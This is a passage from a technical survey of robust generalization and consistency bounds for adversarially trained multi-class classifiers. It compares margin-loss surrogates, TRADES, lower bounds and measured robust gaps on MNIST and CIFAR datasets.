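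Xiao and colleagues prove a similar lower bound with Frobenius norms, using the identity as the activation function, which makes the network a linear classifier. The lower bound contains no factor like √P, so it remains open how much of the dependence on width and depth is necessary. As in the linear case, these results are about the complexity of the margins, and the complexity of the ramp losses can be smaller.

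Limiting the row sums b_j does not remove the √d, because the network in the construction has only two active units in each hidden layer and so needs b_j no larger than 2s_j. When d is large, however, a fixed limit a₁ on the first layer excludes any w that reaches the lower bound. Such a w must spread its weight evenly over all pixels, so its ℓ1 norm is √d times its ℓ2 norm.

The uniform-cover bound assumes such a limit but does not fully exploit it. With a single layer and one score, its perturbation part is of order a₁ε√(d/n). For ℓ1-limited linear classifiers, the corresponding part of Awasthi and colleagues' bound is a₁ε/(2√n), without the √d. For 784 pixels, the uniform-cover part is therefore 28 times larger, ignoring constants and logarithms. Theorem 6 does not justify this factor, because its class has no ℓ1 limit.

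*Bridging the Gap* describes the effect of d in R as minimal and says that rescaling the norms can mitigate it. For images, this is reasonable relative to the clean bound, because an image's Euclidean norm also grows like √d. If the root-mean-square pixel value is q, then r = q√d and R = (q + ε)√d, so the attack increases the factor from r to R, a proportional increase of ε/q at any resolution. For a digit with 100 white pixels out of 784, q is about 0.36, and an attack with ε = 0.1 increases the factor by 28%.

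## Whether minimizing a margin loss minimizes robust error

The surrogates so far are meant to upper-bound the robust 0-1 error, so that a surrogate risk near zero guarantees a robust risk near zero. Often no classifier has a risk that low, because labels are noisy or because inputs of different classes lie within the adversary's reach. We then also want the classifier with the lowest surrogate risk to have the lowest robust risk, and an upper bound alone does not ensure this.

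### A valid bound with the wrong minimum

Suppose every example has the same input, and its label is class 1 with probability 0.4 and classes 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each. Let the scores be constant over the ball, so that an attack has no effect. The table compares the hinge loss max(0, 1 − M) with the ramp loss at γ = 1. Both losses are at least the 0-1 error.

| Scores | Average hinge loss | Average ramp loss | Robust risk |
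|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0.01) | 1.004 | 0.997 | 0.7 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The hinge loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, where its average is 1. If a class with probability p leads by g, its margin is g and every other class has a margin of at most −g. The average loss is then at least p(1 − g) + (1 − p)(1 + g) = 1 + (1 − 2p)g, which exceeds 1 because no class has a probability above 0.4. A tie-breaking rule does not help, because with scores (0, 0, s), the loss approaches 1 as s > 0 shrinks to 0, while the robust risk stays at 0.7. The shifted hinge loss has the same defect. The ramp loss is lowest at a classifier that predicts class 1, which is the correct choice.

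### Consistency within a class of classifiers

Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a thesis whose multi-class part restates joint work with Awasthi, Mao and Mohri from 2022, measures this property for a restricted set H of classifiers, such as linear ones. Write S(h) for the average surrogate loss of h, and mark the lowest value within H with a star. An H-consistency bound states that, for every h in H and every distribution,

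R_rob(h) − R_rob* ≤ f( S(h) − S* ),

where f never decreases. The bound is useful if f(t) goes to zero with t. Older consistency results take H to be all measurable functions and describe only the limit, so they say little about a linear classifier trained on a finite sample.

Most of these bounds also contain minimizability gaps. The gap is the lowest risk of a single classifier in H, minus the average risk we would get by choosing the best classifier from H separately at each input. For the clean 0-1 loss, it is zero when H contains all measurable functions, because one function can make the best choice at every input. For the robust loss, the perturbation balls around nearby inputs overlap, so the best choices can conflict. In the earlier example, where labels alternate on strips of width ε, a constant classifier with the right label resists every attack at any one input, so separate choices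 would give a robust risk of 0. No single classifier gets below 1/2, so the gap is 1/2.

### Why convex losses fail under attack

Zhong studies three families of loss, each built from a non-increasing function Φ. The last column gives f(t) on clean inputs, without the gaps.

| Family | Loss for an example of class y | Clean result for convex Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Φ(M(x, y)) | no useful bound if k ≥ 3 |
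| Sum | Σ over j ≠ y of Φ(h(x, y) − h(x, j)) | none for the hinge if k ≥ 3; √t for the squared hinge; √(2t) for the exponential |
| Constrained | Σ over j ≠ y of Φ(−h(x, j)), with scores that sum to zero | t for the hinge; √t for the squared hinge; √(2t) for the exponential |

None of these functions depends on k. The maximum family does have a bound when some classifier in H labels every example correctly. For the sum family with the hinge, f is at least 1/6 because, with class probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the scores (1, 1, 0) reach the minimum loss of 1.5, but breaking the tie towards class 2 gives an error of 2/3, which is 1/6 above the minimum error of 1/2.

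For robust error, the surrogate is the largest value of the loss over the perturbation ball. Zhong proves that, for two classes and under mild conditions on H, no convex Φ gives a useful bound with this surrogate. With k classes, a single example is enough to show that all three convex families fail.

Let every example have the same input x, with classes 1 and 2 equally likely. Exchanging the scores of these two classes leaves the average loss at x unchanged. The losses are convex in the scores, so averaging the original and exchanged scores cannot increase the loss. This average ties classes 1 and 2 throughout the ball, so no scores have a lower loss than the best tied scores. If those tied scores are tilted slightly, so that class 1 leads on one side of x and class 2 on the other, the adversary can cause an error whichever label occurs. The robust risk is then 1, while always predicting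 class 1 gives 1/2. As the tilt shrinks, the surrogate risk approaches its minimum but the robust risk stays at 1. Hence f is at least 1/2, however small its argument. The tie is harmless on clean inputs, because classes 1 and 2 are equally good predictions.

The ramp loss avoids the problem by giving ties a high loss. In this example, a tie has an average ramp loss of 1, while a lead of γ for class 1 throughout the ball has an average of 1/2. Zhong also announces positive adversarial bounds for all three families. By the argument above, any such bounds that hold for all distributions need a non-convex Φ, and the ramp is the only non-convex function in his list.

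For the ramp loss of the margin, a short proof gives a bound without k. Suppose that H is closed under scaling, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of each of its classifiers. Multiplying the scores of h by a large constant sends the worst-case ramp loss to 0 wherever M_ε > 0 and leaves it at 1 elsewhere, so its average approaches R_rob(h). It follows that S* = R_rob*. Since R_rob(h) ≤ S(h), we get

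R_rob(h) − R_rob* ≤ S(h) − S*

for every distribution and every k, with no gaps.

The generalization bounds need norm limits, so the hypothesis class cannot also be closed under scaling. When the scores are bounded, the ramp loss may never reach zero. For clean inputs, Zhong's bound for linear classifiers with intercepts of size at most B contains the factor 1/min(1, 2B/γ), because at x = 0 the scores equal the intercepts and no margin exceeds 2B. With γ = 1 and B = 0.1, the factor is 5.

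Minimizing a convex loss can again minimize robust error if the labels are not too noisy. For two classes, suppose the probability of each label differs from 1/2 by at least β at every input. If the scores can be large enough and the minimizability gap is negligible, the worst-case hinge loss has a bound with the factor (1 + 2β)/(4β), which is 1 for noiseless labels, 3 for β = 0.1 and 25.5 for β = 0.01.

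### TRADES: separate terms for natural and boundary risk

TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, bounds the natural and boundary risks separately. For two classes it minimizes the average of

Φ(y·h(x)) + max over x' in B(x, ε) of Φ(h(x)·h(x')/λ).

The second term is large when the score changes sign, or nearly does, within the ball. It does not involve the label.

The supporting theorem assumes that Φ(0) ≥ 1 and that Φ is classification-calibrated: whenever one label is more likely, a score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. For every h and every λ > 0,

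R_rob(h) − R_nat* ≤ ψ⁻¹( S(h) − S* ) + average of max Φ(h(x)·h(x')/λ),

where S is now the clean surrogate risk and the stars refer to all measurable functions. The function ψ depends on Φ, and for the hinge ψ(θ) = θ. The proof splits the robust risk into natural and boundary risk. Calibration bounds the excess natural risk. At a boundary error, some x' has h(x)·h(x') ≤ 0, which makes the second term at least 1.

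The theorem compares the robust risk with the lowest natural risk rather than the lowest robust risk. On the alternating strips, the lowest natural risk is 0 and the lowest robust risk is 1/2, so the right-hand side is always at least 1/2. The theorem also doesn't determine which classifier minimizes the objective. With the hinge and λ = 4, the classifier that follows the strips with scores ±1 has an objective of 1.25 and a robust risk of 1, while the best constant classifier has an objective of 1.5 and a robust risk of 1/2. At λ = 1, the constant classifier has the lower objective, so λ determines whether the TRADES objective is lower for the more robust of the two.

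A second theorem shows that no better bound of this form holds for all distributions and classifiers. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tested how tight the bound is on the digits 1 and 3. The two sides differed by about 0.006, but the robust error was also about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounded.

For k classes they replace Φ by the cross-entropy L and move λ outside:

L(p(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x' in B(x, ε) of L(p(x), p(x')),

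where p(x) contains the predicted class probabilities. They call this extension a heuristic and prove nothing about it.

Part of the binary argument does carry over. Suppose that the prediction changes from class a at x to another class at x'. The cross-entropy L(p(x), p(x')) is smallest when p(x') gives both classes the average of their probabilities at x and leaves the others unchanged. No probability then exceeds 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2. For the natural risk, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, prove that the excess error is at most √(2t) when the excess cross-entropy is t, for any k and with zero gaps. Together these facts give a k-class counterpart of the theorem:

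R_rob(h) − R_nat* ≤ √( 2(S(h) − S*) ) + (1/log 2) · average of max L(p(x), p(x')).

This does not cover the Kullback–Leibler version of TRADES, which subtracts the entropy of p(x) from the second term. If the probabilities change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the prediction changes but the divergence is only 0.0008. *THAT* (2021), which proposes a contrastive loss instead, raises the further objection that when there are many classes, the improbable ones dominate the divergence.

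In 2019, Zhang and colleagues varied λ for a ten-class network on CIFAR-10. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

### Losses derived from cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is log(1 + u), where u is the sum of exp(h(x, j) − h(x, y)) over the wrong classes j. Mao and colleagues generalize the logarithm to

T_τ(u) = ( (1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1 ) / (1 − τ),

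which approaches log(1 + u) as τ approaches 1. At τ = 0 the loss belongs to the sum family with the exponential, and at τ = 2 it is 1 minus the predicted probability of the true class. On clean inputs and without gaps, f(t) is √(2t) at τ = 1, at most √(2k^(τ−1)·t) for τ between 1 and 2, and kt at τ = 2. The linear bound at τ = 2 does not make that loss easy to minimize. In the 2023 experiments on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 9.0% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for cross-entropy.

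For the robust case, the paper replaces each exponential with the ramp loss of the same score difference and takes the worst value over the ball. Its theorem bounds the excess robust risk by T_τ(1) times the excess surrogate risk, apart from the gaps, but it should divide by T_τ(1) instead of multiplying. With two classes, τ = 1 and a single misclassified input whose label is deterministic, the excess robust risk is 1 and the excess surrogate risk is log 2, so the printed bound gives 1 ≤ 0.48, which is false. The corrected factor, 1/T_τ(1), does not depend on k. The paper says that the gaps vanish in most common cases, but the alternating strips are an exception.

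Because the ramp is hard to optimize, training uses a smoother upper bound. T_τ is 1-Lipschitz and the ramp is 1/γ-Lipschitz. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst-case loss is therefore at most

(clean loss with all scores divided by γ) + ν · max over x' of ‖Δ(x') − Δ(x)‖₂,

where Δ(x) lists the k − 1 differences between the true class's score and the others, and ν ≥ √(k − 1)/γ.

The guarantee for this smooth loss subtracts the lowest worst-case ramp-based risk rather than the lowest smooth risk, so it is an upper bound but does not establish consistency. For τ ≤ 1 the smooth loss is convex in the scores, and the example with two equally likely classes is a counterexample here too, because a slight tilt barely increases the penalty but leaves the robust risk at 1.

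In 2023, Mao and colleagues trained wide residual networks with this loss at τ = 0.4 and compared them with networks trained with TRADES under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over three runs. AutoAttack combines several attacks.

| Data and network | TRADES, clean | Smooth loss, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack | Smooth loss, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34 | 86.16 | 57.05 | 57.77 |
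| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21 | 85.59 | 56.70 | 57.41 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33 | 84.50 | 55.19 | 55.79 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56 | 63.10 | 29.93 | 31.05 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03 | 93.98 | 57.84 | 58.13 |

The smooth loss did better in every row, though on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the robust gain of 0.29 points is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.19. Under a 40-step PGD attack the robust gains were larger, between 1.4 and 2.4 points, so PGD missed more errors in the networks trained with the smooth loss than in the TRADES networks.

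These results don't test the theory closely, because the experiments set ν = γ = 1, whereas the upper bound requires ν to be at least 3 for ten classes and about 10 for a hundred.

### A floor for every classifier

A high robust error may be unavoidable, whatever loss is minimized. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) computes the lowest worst-case loss that any measurable classifier can reach. It extends earlier work on the 0-1 loss to cross-entropy and other losses.

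For n examples, let qᵢ be the lowest probability that a classifier gives to the true class of example i anywhere in its ball. If the balls of several examples from different classes share a point, the classifier's probabilities at that point sum to 1, so the corresponding qᵢ sum to at most 1. The floor for the worst-case cross-entropy is the minimum of

−(1/n) Σ log qᵢ

under all these constraints. The constraints are linear and the objective is convex, so the problem needs no search over networks. For the 0-1 loss, the objective becomes the average of 1 − qᵢ under the same constraints. A family of power losses connects the two.

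If three examples of different classes have balls that share a point, the best cross-entropy solution is qᵢ = 1/3, which gives lower bounds of log 3 (about 1.10) on the cross-entropy and 2/3 on the robust risk. With many classes there are too many combinations of examples to check, but leaving out constraints never raises the lower bounds, so they remain valid. Checking only pairs of these three examples gives qᵢ = 1/2 and lowers the bounds to 0.69 and 1/2, respectively.

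Comparing a large training cross-entropy with the lower bound on cross-entropy shows whether the loss can still fall. In the example with class probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, no classifier has a cross-entropy below 1.09. Dividing 1.09 by log 2 gives an upper bound of 1.57 on the robust risk, which is vacuous because the risk cannot exceed 1, even though the best classifier has a robust risk of 0.6. The lower bound on the 0-1 loss also bounds cross-entropy from below, but more weakly, since −log q is never below 1 − q.

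Comparing a trained classifier with both floors helps to locate the source of its error:

| Observation | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Robust test error close to the 0-1 floor | overlap between classes or noisy labels |
| Training cross-entropy at its floor, robust training error well above the 0-1 floor | the surrogate |
| Training cross-entropy well above its floor | too small a class of classifiers, or incomplete optimization |
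| Training results close to both floors, robust test error much higher | too few examples |

The example with two equally likely classes and a slight tilt belongs in the second row. Its worst-case cross-entropy is almost at the minimum of log 2, but its robust risk is 1, while the minimum robust risk is 1/2.

A floor computed from a sample is on average no higher than the population floor, because the best classifier for the population is also available on every sample. A positive sample floor shows that some error on the sample is unavoidable. If no two training images of different classes have overlapping balls, the sample floor is zero even when the labels are noisy, so a floor of zero does not show that a classifier could avoid errors on new inputs.

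## The bounds compared with each other and with trained classifiers

A classifier that resists attacks on its training images but not on test images was trained on too few examples. The complexity term in a robust bound limits how much higher the robust error can be on test images than on training images. The table lists the complexity terms of the main bounds, as corrected in earlier sections, without constants, confidence terms or most logarithms.

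| Bound | Classifiers | Attack | Measured on the sample | Complexity term | Dependence on k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | linear, ‖w_j‖₂ ≤ Λ | none | share with M ≤ γ | kΛr/(γ√n) | explicit, linear |
| Yin and colleagues | linear, ‖w_j‖₂ ≤ Λ | ℓ∞ | share with M_ε ≤ γ | (kΛr + k^(3/2)·εΛ√d)/(γ√n) | explicit, k^(3/2) |
| Mustafa and colleagues | linear, Σ‖w_j‖₂² ≤ Λ² | ℓ∞ | share with M_ε ≤ γ | Λ(r + ε√d)·√(d + log k)/(γ√n) | logarithmic, the rest hidden in Λ |
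| Bertolace and colleagues | scores that move by at most ζ | any norm | clean margins, with zero loss from 4ζ | k·Rad(Π₁(H))/ζ | explicit, linear |
| Khim and Loh, tree | networks with D hidden layers | ℓ∞ | margins of the transformed scores | kα(β₂r + β₁ε)·√D/(γ√n) | explicit, linear |
| Yin and colleagues, semidefinite | one hidden layer | ℓ∞ | share with M̂ ≤ γ | (Cr + εb₁b₂)/(γ√n) | hidden in C and b₂ |
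| Xiao and colleagues | networks of any depth | ℓp, here ℓ∞ | share with M_ε ≤ γ | (r + ε√d)·Λ₁⋯Λ_L·√P/(γ√n) | hidden in P and Λ_L |

Here r is the largest Euclidean length of an input and P is the number of weights. The other symbols are the norm limits from the sections on each bound. With those limits fixed, every term falls as 1/√n. In the Lipschitz bound, ζ replaces γ and also contains the dependence on ε and d.

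### Where the perturbation enters

For two classes and a linear score w·x with ‖w‖₂ ≤ Λ and ‖w‖₁ ≤ B, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. The bound on the exact worst-case loss subtracts this amount from the margin of each training example and adds at most εB/(γ√n) to the complexity term.

In the version where the ramp's width γ is separate from ζ, the Lipschitz bound has the same complexity term as without an attack and subtracts ζ = εB from every margin, whichever w training selects. If ‖w‖₁ = B, both bounds subtract the same amount, and the Lipschitz bound is better because its complexity term is smaller. If ‖w‖₁ is half of B, the Lipschitz bound subtracts twice as much as the attack can take away, and more data does not reduce this excess.

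Rounding combines the advantages of both. We divide the possible values of ε‖w‖₁ into N equal steps and apply the Lipschitz bound at each step with failure probability δ/N. For a given w, we use the first step at or above ε‖w‖₁. The subtracted amount is then too large by at most one step, and the only other loosening of the bound comes from an extra log N inside the confidence term.

With ε = 0.1, Λ = 1 and d = 784, ε‖w‖₁ is at most 2.8, so steps of 0.01 give N = 280. For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, this N raises the confidence term from 0.005 to 0.0085. At γ = 0.1, the perturbation part of the exact bound can reach 0.11.

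The factor √d in that part therefore comes from the contraction step. The attack lowers all margins of a given classifier by the same amount, which adds little to the class's ability to fit random signs once the ramp limits the losses to between 0 and 1. The dimension still affects the sample loss, because ε‖w‖₁ can be as large as ε√d·‖w‖₂.

For k classes there is one such number for each pair of classes. The same argument replaces the k^(3/2) term of Yin and colleagues by

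√( k(k − 1)·log N / (4n) ),

which grows linearly in k and contains neither γ nor √d. In the earlier MNIST example with p = 2, steps of 0.01 reduce the perturbation term from 0.72 to about 0.05 for ten classes and from 22.9 to about 0.51 for a hundred. The natural complexity term remains.

### The claim of a constant price

Bertolace and colleagues describe robustness as introducing a constant factor into the bound. Their robust bound contains 2 Rad(H), where their natural bound contains Rad(H). They get the 2 by setting the grid ratio τ equal to ζ, which they assume is greater than 1, so that 2τ/ζ = 2.

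Both bounds use the shifted hinge loss at ζ as their sample loss. Without an adversary, one could use a much less demanding loss, so the comparison leaves out the main penalty for robustness. The quoted natural bound is also for functions that take only the values −1 and +1. A Lipschitz function with only these two values is constant on any connected input space, so the two bounds apply to different function classes.

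The sample loss also depends implicitly on the dimension, because ζ = ε‖w‖₁ for a linear score under an ℓ∞ attack. With d = 784, ε = 0.1 and ‖w‖₂ = 1, a classifier with equal weights has ζ = 2.8.

An image with 100 white pixels on a black background gives the equal-weight classifier a score of at most 100/28, or about 3.6. Its shifted hinge loss is then at least 2 − 3.6/2.8, or about 0.72, so the bound never falls below 0.72 on a sample of such images, however large the sample. More generally, if inputs have length at most r, the loss of an equal-weight classifier with ‖w‖₂ = 1 is at least 1 once ε√d reaches r.

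### Ten and a hundred classes in one setting

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 can share one setting because both have 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so d = 3,072. Let ε = 8/255, the usual attack size for these images, and let every image have a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5. Then r is about 27.7, and the largest perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 1.7.

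The bounds also depend on γ relative to the norm limits. In the next table, γ is half the largest clean margin that these limits allow, except where the Lipschitz bound determines the width. For linear classifiers, this means γ = Λr. The table shows only the complexity terms, which include the factor of 2 from the uniform bound.

| Bound | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, linear | 0.18 | 1.79 |
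| Exact worst-case loss, linear, as repaired | 0.20 | 2.35 |
| Lipschitz, linear, ramp width 2ζ | 1.43 | 14.3 |
| Lipschitz, linear, ramp width γ | 0.18 | 1.79 |
| Tree transformation, one hidden layer | 0.41 | 4.14 |
| Xiao and colleagues, one hidden layer of 100 units | 480 | 486 |

With a hundred classes, all of these bounds are vacuous. The main cause is the number of classes rather than the attack, since the natural bound is already 1.79. With ten classes, four of the six terms are below 1.

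The two Lipschitz rows differ because 2ζ is only about 6% of the largest possible margin. Training examples reach zero loss more easily with a ramp this narrow, but its slope is steep. With the wider ramp, a training example has zero loss only if its clean margin is at least γ + 2ζ, about 1.13γ.

The choice of γ favors the bounds. If γ falls to about a tenth of the largest possible margin, the first two bounds become vacuous for ten classes as well. For these bounds to be non-vacuous, most training images would need margins above that level, which is hard for a linear classifier to achieve on CIFAR-10.

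The network bound of Xiao and colleagues barely depends on k, because the first layer contains almost all the weights. Going from ten to a hundred classes adds 9,000 weights to the original count of about 308,000. The table also leaves out any growth in the norm of the last layer, since γ grows with the norm limits. The number of weights alone makes the bound vacuous. Reducing the complexity term to 1 for ten classes would require more than 11 billion images.

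### Measured gaps

In 2018, Yin and colleagues cited an experiment in which the robust generalization gap on CIFAR-10 was 49 percentage points. The gap was about 20 points for the methods from 2020 and 2021 that Xiao and colleagues cite. Newer methods may have changed both the accuracy and the gap.

Xiao and colleagues also trained 88 VGG convolutional networks with 11 to 19 layers. They used PGD with ε = 8/255, taking 20 steps in adversarial training and 40 in the tests. The next table gives the errors of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

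| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | clean | 0 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | attacked | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Adversarial | clean | 0 | 26.34 | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | attacked | 0.02 | 58.92 | 58.90 |

The second row has no gap because the network misclassifies every training and test image under attack. The last row shows the gap under PGD, which can differ from the true robust gap.

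### Measured weight norms

For each network, Xiao and colleagues divided the product of the layers' Frobenius norms by the fifth percentile of the training margins. For adversarial training, they computed the margins on attacked images. Their bounds for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 exceed 10⁹, or 4 million after dividing by √50,000. They name this looseness as the main limitation of their work.

The norms may explain differences between networks even if the bounds are far too large. In these experiments, adversarial training consistently produced larger norm products and somewhat smaller margins than ordinary training of the same architecture. Norm products also grow with network size, so Xiao and colleagues compare only networks of the same architecture.

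Each gap is treated as proportional to the product of two factors, one containing the norms and the margin, and the other containing the input size, the attack, the architecture and n. The resulting bounds have the same order as the measured gaps of 10.45, 26.34 and 58.90. The first two gaps are both for clean images, so the weight norms may contribute to the increase from 10.45 to 26.34.

The comparison between 26.34 and 58.90 is less convincing. The robust bound contains the network's width as a factor, while the clean bound used here does not, because its proof uses a different method. Even at ε = 0, the robust bound would be hundreds of times larger than the clean one for a network with hundreds of units per layer. In the CIFAR setting above, ε itself increases the bound by only about 6%, while the measured gap more than doubles.

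Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, tests the role of the norms more directly. It reduced both the norm products and the robust gap of VGG-16 and VGG-19. But the training error of VGG-16 rose as the penalty increased from 0.001 to 0.009, where training and test errors were both 90%, chance level for ten classes. Part of the reduction in the gap therefore comes from a worse fit to the training images. The lowest norm measure that adversarial training reached in this range was 6.01 × 10¹², still about three times the 1.90 × 10¹² of ordinary training.

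### Whether the number of classes causes the larger gap

On CIFAR-100, the robust test accuracy of VGG-19 rose from 12% with 10,000 training images to 21% with 50,000. With ordinary training, its clean accuracy rose from 32% to 62% over the same range. Because adversarial training fitted nearly all the training images, the robust gap at 50,000 images was roughly 80 points, compared with 59 on CIFAR-10. The norm products were also larger, with plotted values from about 10¹² to 10²², compared with about 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶ on CIFAR-10.

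A larger gap with more classes is consistent with the bounds, but CIFAR-100 also has fewer images per class and finer distinctions between classes, which could also widen the gap. The CIFAR-10 training sets in these experiments average 1,000 to 5,000 images per class, and the CIFAR-100 sets average 100 to 500. Xiao and colleagues add that 50,000 images are too few to train VGG networks to acceptable accuracy on CIFAR-100, which makes trends in the norms hard to interpret.

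The other experiments in the preceding sections do not isolate the effect of k either. Yin and colleagues used ten classes throughout, and Bertolace and colleagues used two. Mao and colleagues tested both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but switching between these datasets again changes the number of images per class and the difficulty along with k.

Training on random subsets of the CIFAR-100 classes, with 500 images from each class, would make the total sample size n grow in proportion to the number of classes k. With fixed norms and margins, a complexity term proportional to k/√n would increase about 3.2-fold from ten to a hundred classes, while one that depends on k only through a logarithm would fall to roughly a third. A second series with n fixed would separate the effect of k from that of n. Choosing subsets on which ordinary training reaches similar clean accuracy would partly control for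 difficulty.

### Counting the permitted corruptions

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour study an adversary who can choose among a finite number of corrupted versions of each input. They write k for this number, which has nothing to do with the number of classes, so call it c here. As Bertolace and colleagues quote their 2019 result, a sample size of order

(1/a²)·( c·log(c)·V + log(1/δ) )

is enough for accuracy a, where V is the VC dimension. Xiao and colleagues quote a later version from 2022 in which c and V appear under a square root, apart from logarithms.

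Such a bound suits an adversary with few options. If the adversary can shift an image by at most one pixel horizontally and vertically, c is 9. For pixel attacks, even a grid with three values for each of 784 pixels gives c = 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, whose square root is about 10¹⁸⁷. Xiao and colleagues object that the full ℓ∞ ball contains infinitely many inputs.

For two classes, a counting argument reduces the dependence on c to a logarithm. With c corruptions per example, the n examples have at most nc corrupted versions, and by Sauer's lemma a class of VC dimension V can label these in at most (enc/V)^V ways. The labelings determine every worst-case 0-1 loss, so the complexity of these losses is of order √(V·log(nc)/n). For the three-value grid, log c is proportional to d and is about 861. This adds a factor of order √d, the same factor that Mustafa and colleagues obtain from their grid.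 Unlike their bound, this argument does not cover corruptions between the grid points.

### PAC-Bayesian bounds

A PAC-Bayesian bound applies to a random classifier whose weights come from a distribution Q. Training may determine Q, but one must fix a reference distribution P before seeing the sample. As with the Rademacher bound, the standard theorem also covers worst-case losses. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q has an average robust risk of at most

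(average worst-case loss on the sample) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. The adversary may see the drawn weights before choosing an attack. The number of classes does not appear explicitly, but it can affect the divergence through the weights of the last layer.

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is below 0.1 when the divergence is below about 990. If P and Q are Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation s for every weight, their centres can then be at most about 44s apart. A larger s allows a greater distance, but the network must stay robust when that much noise is added to every weight.

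Training on half of the images and centring both P and Q on the result makes the divergence zero. The square root is then 0.013 on the remaining 25,000 images, so the bound is non-vacuous unless the certified loss on those images is too close to 1. This amounts to a bound from a separate test set and does not explain why training generalizes.

A bound for the trained network itself must limit how much the noise in the weights can change its margins. Neyshabur and colleagues did this in 2018 for clean inputs, and their bound contains a product of spectral norms. According to Xiao and colleagues, later PAC-Bayesian work in 2018 and 2023 extended this approach to attacks. These margin bounds also depend on products of norms, so the small divergence in the example above does not carry over to them.

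### Average distance to the decision boundary

Another approach starts from robustness and bounds the clean error. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) define the class stability S of a two-class classifier as the average Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest input that gets the other prediction. They assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry with a constant c (no longer the number of corruptions), meaning that any bounded L-Lipschitz function differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

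For a finite class F with log|F| ≥ n and stability above S for every classifier, their refined theorem bounds the Rademacher complexity by a constant times the largest of

1/√n, (1/S)·√( c·log|F| / (nd) ) and 2exp(−dS²/(8c)).

The first theorem also requires mild conditions on the input space and the decision regions. If p bounded weights are rounded to a grid, log|F| is of order p. The dimension d is now in the denominator because, under isoperimetry, Lipschitz functions vary less as d grows. A second theorem covers infinite classes by replacing S with the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant.

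If even the best classifier in the class has a positive error on the population, a classifier that fits the training labels much better than this can have high stability only if p is of order nd. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, while n is 50,000.

The theorem's assumptions give a bound on the boundary risk, although the theorem does not bound robust risk. The distance to the decision boundary is 1-Lipschitz, so it concentrates around S. For an ℓ2 attack with ε < S, the boundary risk is therefore at most 2exp(−d(S − ε)²/(2c)). Adding the natural risk to this gives a bound on the robust risk.

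Isoperimetry is a restrictive assumption here. The signed distance, which is positive for one prediction and negative for the other, also concentrates around its mean. For the third term in the theorem to be below 0.1, S must be at least 4.9√(c/d), and the classifier then gives the same prediction on at least 88% of inputs. A more stable classifier is even closer to constant, so it has little use when the two classes are equally common. Von Berg and colleagues mention an extension to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, which would avoid this problem if each class had its own component.

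For more than two classes, they compare each class with all the others and add the resulting complexities. This again introduces a factor linear in k.

Their experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained fully connected networks of different widths to at least 99% training accuracy. Stability rose with width and followed the same trend as test accuracy, which stayed around 50%. Standard weight norms did not track test accuracy as well. The norms that separate ordinary from adversarial training in Xiao and colleagues' experiments may therefore predict accuracy poorly across networks of different sizes.

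The stability values are estimates from attacks, and a successful attack may overstate the distance to the boundary by missing the nearest point on it. Von Berg and colleagues call their values conservative lower bounds, but this is certain only for images on which every attack failed. For those images, they recorded the largest radius tested.
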